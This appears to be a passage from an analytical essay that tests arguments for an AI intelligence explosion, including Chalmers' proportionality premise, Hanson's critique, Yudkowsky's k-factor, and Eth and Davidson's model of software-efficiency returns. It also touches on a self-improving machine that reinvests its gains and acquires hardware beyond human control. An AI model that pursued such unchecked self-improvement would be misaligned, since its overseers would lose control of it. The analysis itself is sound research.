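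The third premise rests on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than 100 times as intelligent as the original designer. But if the gains are 10%, then 5%, then 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%, even though every generation improves on the last.

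Chalmers thinks diminishing returns of this kind are perhaps the most serious obstacle within the argument itself. His main reply is that small differences between people have large effects on what they design. He compares Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing important. This comparison is weak evidence, because Turing could draw on decades of other people's logic and engineering, and Chalmers has no scale to show that the difference between the two people was small.

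Massimo Pigliucci, another philosopher, heard Chalmers present the argument and complained in an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that Chalmers had consistently refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. The published paper does define them, but in terms of a measure of intelligence that Chalmers assumes exists. He admits that one might question this assumption.

### Replacing "intelligence" with something definite

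One way to check the argument is to replace "intelligence" with something a tester could measure and see what happens to each premise.

| Meaning of "intelligence" | There will be AI and AI+ | AI+ will lead to AI++ |
|---|---|---|
| Skill at proving theorems | True of AI, and at least nearly true of AI+ | Unsupported |
| Score on Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities | Plausible | False, because the score stops at 100 |
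| Score on an index with no maximum | Plausible if past trends continue | Unsupported |
| Skill at designing AI, judged by how well the resulting AI designs AI | Not settled by success in mathematics | Circular |
| Skill at designing AI, judged by how much computation the resulting AI saves | Not settled by success in mathematics | An open factual question |

**Proving theorems.** A tester could count how many problems on a fixed list of open conjectures a system proves on a given budget. The average adult would prove none, so machines passed that level long ago. But the argument that AI+ will lead to AI++ relies on more intelligent systems being better designers, and a better theorem prover isn't necessarily a better designer. EQP, which proved the Robbins conjecture, couldn't design even a pocket calculator. A modern language model can do much more than EQP, but evidence of its design ability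 has to come from watching it design things.

If intelligence is defined as a general test score with a maximum of 100, no machine can be as far above 100 points as we are above a mouse. An index without a maximum, such as Epoch AI's, avoids this problem. But the third premise would then mean that a model with a higher index can design models with a proportionately higher index. The past rise of the index doesn't show this, because people were doing much of the research and buying far more computing power during that time.

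*We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*, a blog post that defends intelligence as a coherent concept, points out that people's verbal and mathematical SAT scores correlate at 0.72. Correlations like this are a good reason to use one word for many human abilities, but they don't show how much better a machine's designs get when its score goes up, which is the subject of the proportionality thesis.

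**Designing AI.** This meaning suits the argument best, and some of its defenders use it explicitly. Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes Muehlhauser and Salamon, whose account of the transition begins when programmers build a machine that is better than humans at designing AI. The natural way to measure this ability is by the AI that a designer produces, but if we judge that AI by how well it designs AI in turn, the measure is circular. "Better designers produce better designers" is then true by definition, and it gives us no reason to think that a given machine can produce anything better than itself.

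We can break the circle by judging the product in some other way, for example by how much computation it needs to reach a fixed score on a fixed test. The third premise is then a claim about the world that might be false. The conclusion also becomes narrower, because a machine that was extremely good at reducing the computation needed would not necessarily be able to cure a disease.

Chalmers anticipated much of this in a second version of his argument, where he doesn't mention intelligence. This version requires an ability *G*, such as programming, such that increasing a system's *G* increases its ability to create systems with more *G* at least proportionally. It also requires an ability *H* that we care about, such as solving scientific problems, and some link that makes *H* rise once *G* has risen far enough. The link can be indirect. For example, a system that programs brilliantly might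 not be happy itself, but it might be able to create happy systems. Chalmers considers it an open question how closely such abilities are linked.

Popular versions of the takeoff argument usually change the meaning of "intelligent" partway through. Someone might say that a machine has proved the Riemann hypothesis and is therefore more intelligent than any mathematician, that more intelligent machines can build more intelligent machines, and that machines will therefore soon be intelligent enough to do anything. "Intelligent" means good at proving theorems in the first claim, good at designing AI in the second, and good at everything in the third. Each claim can seem reasonable on its own, but combining them requires evidence that the three abilities rise together in machines.

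### Hanson's theory of betterness

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, made fun of this in a 2011 blog post, *The Betterness Explosion*. He imagined someone discovering the basics of a grand unified theory of betterness. She uses it to become healthier, richer, sexier and better organised, and also to improve the theory. After a few rounds she is so much better at everything that she can win elections, build weapons and take over the world, so it would be very important for her to be a nice person.

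Hanson argued that nobody worries about an explosion of "betterness", because "better" describes what we want and there is probably no single thing behind it to discover. He thought people who feared an intelligence explosion used "intelligence" to mean little more than mental betterness. An intelligent thing has many useful abilities, and making it more intelligent requires improving many of them. He allowed that taking away a drug that has dulled someone's mind will improve many abilities at once, but thought this was otherwise very hard to do. He also thought that useful theories tend to improve only a narrow range of abilities.

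The history of language models counts against part of Hanson's argument. Training larger models on more text improved their performance on law examinations, programming and translation together, which looks a lot like a general method for mental betterness. But the method worked mainly by using more computing power and data, which cost money and take time to obtain. Hanson was arguing against the idea that one machine could discover a powerful theory and improve itself enormously in days or weeks, and the success of large models is not much evidence for that idea.

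In a later book that Muehlhauser quotes, Hanson says that advocates of a sudden local explosion believe there is an undiscovered set of design innovations that one team could find first and keep secret for long enough. One of their reasons is the common factor behind people's IQ scores. That is a poor reason, because the factor describes only differences between people, so we can't use it to predict what a new design would achieve.

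Hanson also replied directly to Muehlhauser and Salamon in a short comment, which a LessWrong contributor later reproduced as *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import”*. They had feared that machines superior to us in manufacturing, scientific discovery, charisma and strategy might inadvertently destroy what we value. Hanson quoted the passage with "descendants" in place of "machines" and "AI", and it still made sense. He argued that human capacities have long been growing at an increasing rate, and that values change faster when capacities do. Older generations therefore live to see more powerful successors whose values they dislike. In his view, it hardly matters whether those successors are machines, or whether their power comes from intelligence or brute strength.

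The contributor who copied out the reply objected that one could also call a nuclear weapon or a computer virus our descendant, but that wouldn't mean we should treat it like a child. This is a fair objection to Hanson's reassuring comparison, because somebody has to show that the machines would resemble our children in the ways that matter. But Hanson was right that the worry doesn't depend on the word "intelligence", since people who lost control of their future to a stupid but powerful successor would be no better off.

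In his reply to Chalmers, Hanson asked what it could mean to be as far beyond the cleverest human as that person is beyond a mouse. For many mental tasks, he wrote, our civilisation is already that far beyond our ancestors of 100,000 years ago. He preferred to extrapolate from past growth rates. The human population doubled about every 100,000 years among foragers and about every 1,000 years among farmers, and the industrial economy has doubled about every 15 years. Growth became about 100 times faster at the first change and 67 times faster at the next. Another speedup of that size would bring the doubling time down to two or three months.

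That would be an astonishing takeoff. Hanson reached this conclusion without ranking any minds, because he used population and economic output, which can be counted. His argument is weaker because he had only two earlier changes to extrapolate from.

### Yudkowsky's answer about definitions

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, replied to critics who wanted a definition of intelligence before anything else. He imagined early scientists wondering why fire is hot and being asked what they meant by "fire". They would have done better to point at the bright orange stuff coming out of the sticks and start investigating. Defining fire as the release of phlogiston would have been a mistake, because phlogiston doesn't exist. Yudkowsky does define intelligence, in terms of optimization power and efficiency, but he regards that definition as part of his theory and not as part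 of the question.

Yudkowsky also warned against winning the argument by definition. One author had defined self-improvement as an increase in the complexity of an isolated program and proved that it must be extremely slow. Yudkowsky replied that if a program works on its own code for a week and then solves a major problem in biology, it doesn't matter whether its complexity increased in that sense.

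He wanted to ask how much more mental work a machine gets back when it invests mental work in making itself, or its successor, better at mental work. The LessWrong article *intelligence explosion* similarly defines the explosion by fast and consistent returns on this investment over an extended period.

Yudkowsky illustrated this with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. Whether the reaction grows depends on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that result from each old one. Starting with 1,000 neutrons, a reactor with *k* = 0.99 has about 370 left after 100 rounds, and a reactor with *k* = 1.01 has about 2,700. Fermi's reactor had a *k* of only 1.0006, but its output doubled every two minutes, growing about 16,000-fold in the 28 minutes before he shut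 it down.

Yudkowsky described three possible futures to match:

- In an intelligence *fizzle*, *k* is below 1. Most problems get exponentially harder, so a machine that invests an amount of work *w* in itself gets back only about log *w*. If *w* is 1,000, the natural logarithm is 6.908. Adding this to the original investment raises the return to 6.915, and further rounds make almost no difference.
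- In an intelligence *combustion*, *k* is slightly above 1. Machines gradually take over more of the world's mental work, and the economy speeds up over years.
- In an intelligence *explosion*, *k* is well above 1 and the machine can reinvest quickly, for example by rewriting its own code instead of waiting for somebody to build a chip factory.

Yudkowsky thought the explosion more likely, partly because evolution did not seem to need exponentially more effort for each improvement in our ancestors' brains. He did not claim to have calculated *k*, and he proposed that all sides write down their assumed returns as formulas that historical evidence could contradict.

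He was right that a definition can come later. Examples of intelligence are enough for asking whether gains in machine intelligence would lead to further gains. But anyone who claims that *k* is above 1 has to say what they are counting. Fermi could give a value for *k* because he knew he was counting neutrons.

### Why a ranking can't explode

*Against the singularity hypothesis* also requires any argument for a takeoff to specify a quantity before claiming that its growth will accelerate. The quantity it examines is the general intelligence of artificial agents. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers similarly defines an intelligence explosion as a rapid increase in intelligence. But "rapid increase" has no meaning if intelligence can only be measured on an ordinal scale.

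Suppose that a measure of machine intelligence, *I*, follows the formula *I* = 1/(1 − *t*), where *t* is the time in decades from now. It reaches infinity after one decade. A second measure, *K* = 1 − 1/*I*, ranks systems in the same order, because a system with a higher *I* always has a higher *K*. But *K* = *t*, so *K* rises at a constant rate.

| Time in decades | *I* | log₁₀ *I* | *K* |
|---|---|---|---|
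| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2 | 0.99 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | 1 |

The same machines show an explosion on the first measure and, on the last, steady progress that will never go above 1. Conversely, anyone can turn steady progress into an explosion by stretching the top of the scale.

Chalmers acknowledges that if the argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for a rescaled one, "perhaps a logarithmic measure". A logarithm isn't always enough, though. It turns ordinary exponential growth into a straight line, but the logarithm of the growth in the table still becomes infinite at *t* = 1. A note in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* gives an equation whose solution behaves this way. To deal with rescaling, Chalmers allows only measures that agree well enough with our intuitions about intelligence.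 Most people have the intuition that we are far more intelligent than a mouse, but not whether we are ten times or a million times as intelligent, and the argument needs something like that number.

Computer chess shows that the choice of scale matters even when both scales have good units. Yudkowsky notes that exponentially more computing power seems to bring only linear gains in a chess program's Elo rating. A given rating gap between two players always implies the same expected result. Suppose each doubling of computing power adds 50 rating points. After ten doublings, the program examines about a thousand times as many positions and its rating is 500 points higher, enough to take about 95% of the points in games against the original version. The same improvement is exponential when measured by positions examined and linear when measured by rating.

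Neither is wrong, and they can convert one figure into the other. But they cannot call the chess program's progress explosive without naming the unit. *I* and *K* have no units, so we have no reason to prefer one to the other.

Speed has units, which gives an advantage to one of the arguments Chalmers discusses. Suppose computers double in speed after every two years of work by their designers, and the designers are programs that run on the new computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings take four years in total. Physics rules out infinitely many doublings, but the claim is still definite enough to check, for example by asking whether the tenth doubling would need no more work than the first.

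### A model with a unit

Later work focuses less on intelligence and more on research. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, AI able to replace human research labour would probably compress decades of progress into years or months. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) gave a simple model of how this might happen in AI research.

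Their quantity is software efficiency, which doubles when a new program needs half as much computation as the old one to reach the same performance. Changing the scale of the graph wouldn't make the doubling disappear, because the new program would still use less electricity to reach that performance.

The central number is *r*, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Cumulative input means all the research anyone has done on the subject so far. If *r* is 1.2, doubling that total doubles efficiency 1.2 times, so doubling efficiency once requires the total to grow by a factor of 2^(1/1.2), or about 1.78.

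Suppose researchers have done 100 units of work so far. Doubling efficiency takes another 78 units, for a total of 178. Doubling it again takes another 139 units, for a total of 317. Each doubling therefore requires 1.78 times as much work as the one before.

If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, however, the researchers also improve. Twice the efficiency means that twice as many copies can run on the same chips, so the work gets done twice as fast. The next doubling takes 1.78/2 = 0.89 times as long as the last. In general, the time for each doubling is the time for the previous one multiplied by

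2^(1/*r* − 1).

This factor is below 1 when *r* is above 1, so progress speeds up. When *r* is below 1, progress slows down, even though AI does all the work and keeps getting better at it. The table uses an assumed first doubling time of six months.

| *r* | Second doubling | Third doubling | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8.1 months | 10.9 months | 27 years |
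| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 4.8 months | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 4.2 months | 3.0 months | 1.7 years |

Even with *r* = 1.2, a thousandfold gain takes just over three years. Over the first few years, the time for the first doubling matters at least as much as *r*. If the first doubling took one month instead of six, every figure in the table would be a sixth as large, and the thousandfold gain would take just over six months.

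The model also can't be right forever. With *r* = 1.2 and a first doubling of six months, efficiency would become infinite after about four and a half years. No program can do useful work with zero computation, so *r* must eventually fall. The important question is whether it falls after three doublings or thirty.

Doubling efficiency lets a company run twice as many copies of a model, or train a better model for the same money, but it doesn't double intelligence or anything else one might care about. How much better the new model is depends on the test, as it did in chess. Progress with a fixed number of chips is also slower than people may expect from recent years, when companies were adding hardware too. If software accounted for half of that progress, software alone would have to improve six times as fast as before to produce three years' worth of progress in one year.

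### How much anyone knows about *r*

Estimates of *r* from past data depend on who counts as a researcher. If total research in a field has grown from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years while efficiency has risen 2.3-fold, *r* is about 1.2, because 2^1.2 is about 2.3. But if that count leaves out enough people that the true total tripled, *r* is only about 0.76, and the prediction changes from acceleration to slowdown.

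Eth and Davidson relied partly on estimates of *r* for several kinds of software by researchers at Epoch AI. The estimate was a little below 1 for Stockfish, a chess program, and above 1 for computer vision, with large uncertainty in both cases. Eth and Davidson thought it quite plausible that *r* was high enough for progress to accelerate, but the evidence can't rule out a value below 1. Chess programs, image recognition and language models probably don't all have the same *r*.

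The assumption about experiments may matter more. In the past, AI researchers had more and more computing power for experiments. If some of the gains came from that, an estimate based on the number of researchers overstates how much the researchers contributed. When AI takes over the research on a fixed number of chips, the number of researchers grows without any increase in the chips available for experiments.

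Suppose the rate of research depends equally on researchers and experiments, so that doubling the researchers alone multiplies that rate by √2, about 1.41. If each doubling of efficiency still requires 1.78 times as much research as the last, it now takes 1.78/1.41 = 1.26 times as long. Successive doublings take 6, 7.6 and 9.5 months, so there is no takeoff even though *r* is 1.2. Under this assumption, takeoff would require *r* to be above 2.

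That version is probably too pessimistic, because more efficient software also reduces the compute that many experiments need. Machines might also choose better experiments than people, or learn more from small ones. But the calculation shows that someone who agrees with Eth and Davidson about *r* can still disagree with them about whether progress will accelerate.

The model also assumes that a better research program is available as soon as somebody invents it. In practice, a company may have to train a new AI model for weeks or months to benefit from it. Unless those training runs got shorter as well, they would set a minimum time for each round.

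### Measuring a speed-up

Anthropic's test for AI-driven acceleration is whether AI has doubled the pace of progress and kept it there, which is a more modest change than an intelligence explosion. The test's great advantage is that the answer could be "no". It also avoids the word "intelligence", because the doubling can be defined as two years of progress, at some earlier rate, in a single year.

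Passing the test would not establish a takeoff. If AI doubled the speed of research only once, progress would stay twice as fast but would not keep accelerating. To show that progress is compounding, Anthropic would have to find that the faster research had produced tools that made the next round faster still. It would also have to separate the effect of AI from that of extra staff and chips, which might have doubled the speed on their own.

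The share of the work that AI does is a poor measure of how much AI speeds up the work. Suppose that half the time on a research project goes on writing code and the other half on waiting for experiments. If AI writes the code ten times as fast, the project takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of its original time, a speed-up of about 1.8. A company in this position could truthfully announce that AI writes all its code, but the project would be at most twice as fast, even if writing the code took no time.

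Asking the researchers how much faster they work is not a reliable alternative. In 2025 METR, which tests AI systems, ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The programmers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, so the 19% figure is weak evidence about programmers now. But the misjudgement in the trial is still a good reason to be careful with a company's estimates of its own speed.

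This applies to Anthropic's test too, since the company reports on itself. Its staff know the work far better than outsiders do, but outsiders can't inspect the projects it abandoned or find out how fast the same people would have worked without Claude. A company could measure that speed by doing what METR did and withholding its best model from randomly selected projects. It would risk losing ground to competitors, which may be why companies prefer surveys.

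### What proofs can add, and what has to wait

Mathematics does contribute something to AI research. Training a language model consists largely of multiplying huge tables of numbers, so a better way to multiply them saves money immediately. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to write and test programs, had made an important part of the code for training its Gemini models 23% faster. This cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

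That is a real example of AI improving the process that makes AI. A machine that is good at mathematics should do well at this kind of task, because tests can show whether the new code gives the right answers and runs faster. But halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of 1%, and the easiest ones probably come first.

A theorem can also save researchers wasted effort, for example by showing that a method will never find the best answer, however long it runs. Theorems are less useful for predicting what will work. A new training method might provably reach the best possible settings, but only under assumptions that real models don't satisfy. Nobody can prove from a definition that a particular mixture of novels, textbooks and code will produce a model that is good at chemistry, so researchers have to train the model and see. Hall made a similar point to Kruel, saying that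 resources limit research more than cleverness does.

Yudkowsky has a good example of what happens when only one part of a job becomes easy. Suppose a meal consists of a hot dog and a bun. Every bun takes one unit of effort, but the first hot dog takes one unit, the second two, the third three, and so on. Nine meals take 45 units for the hot dogs and nine for the buns, or 54 in total. Now suppose a new factory makes buns with no effort. Ten hot dogs take 55 units, so 54 units still aren't enough for a tenth meal. If proofs are the buns and experiments are the hot dogs, a perfect theorem prover could make very little difference to the speed of AI research.

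The comparison is unfair to machines that can also design experiments, write the code for them and interpret the results. But even those machines would need chips, and a faster designer can't get a factory built overnight. This is why Yudkowsky expected a self-improving machine to start with its software. An investment that returns 0.1% every hour grows more than 6,000-fold in a year if the machine can keep reinvesting the gains, far more than one that returns 100-fold after a year. He also expected the machine to run out of improvements to its code at some point, and by then it would need to be clever or rich enough to get better hardware.
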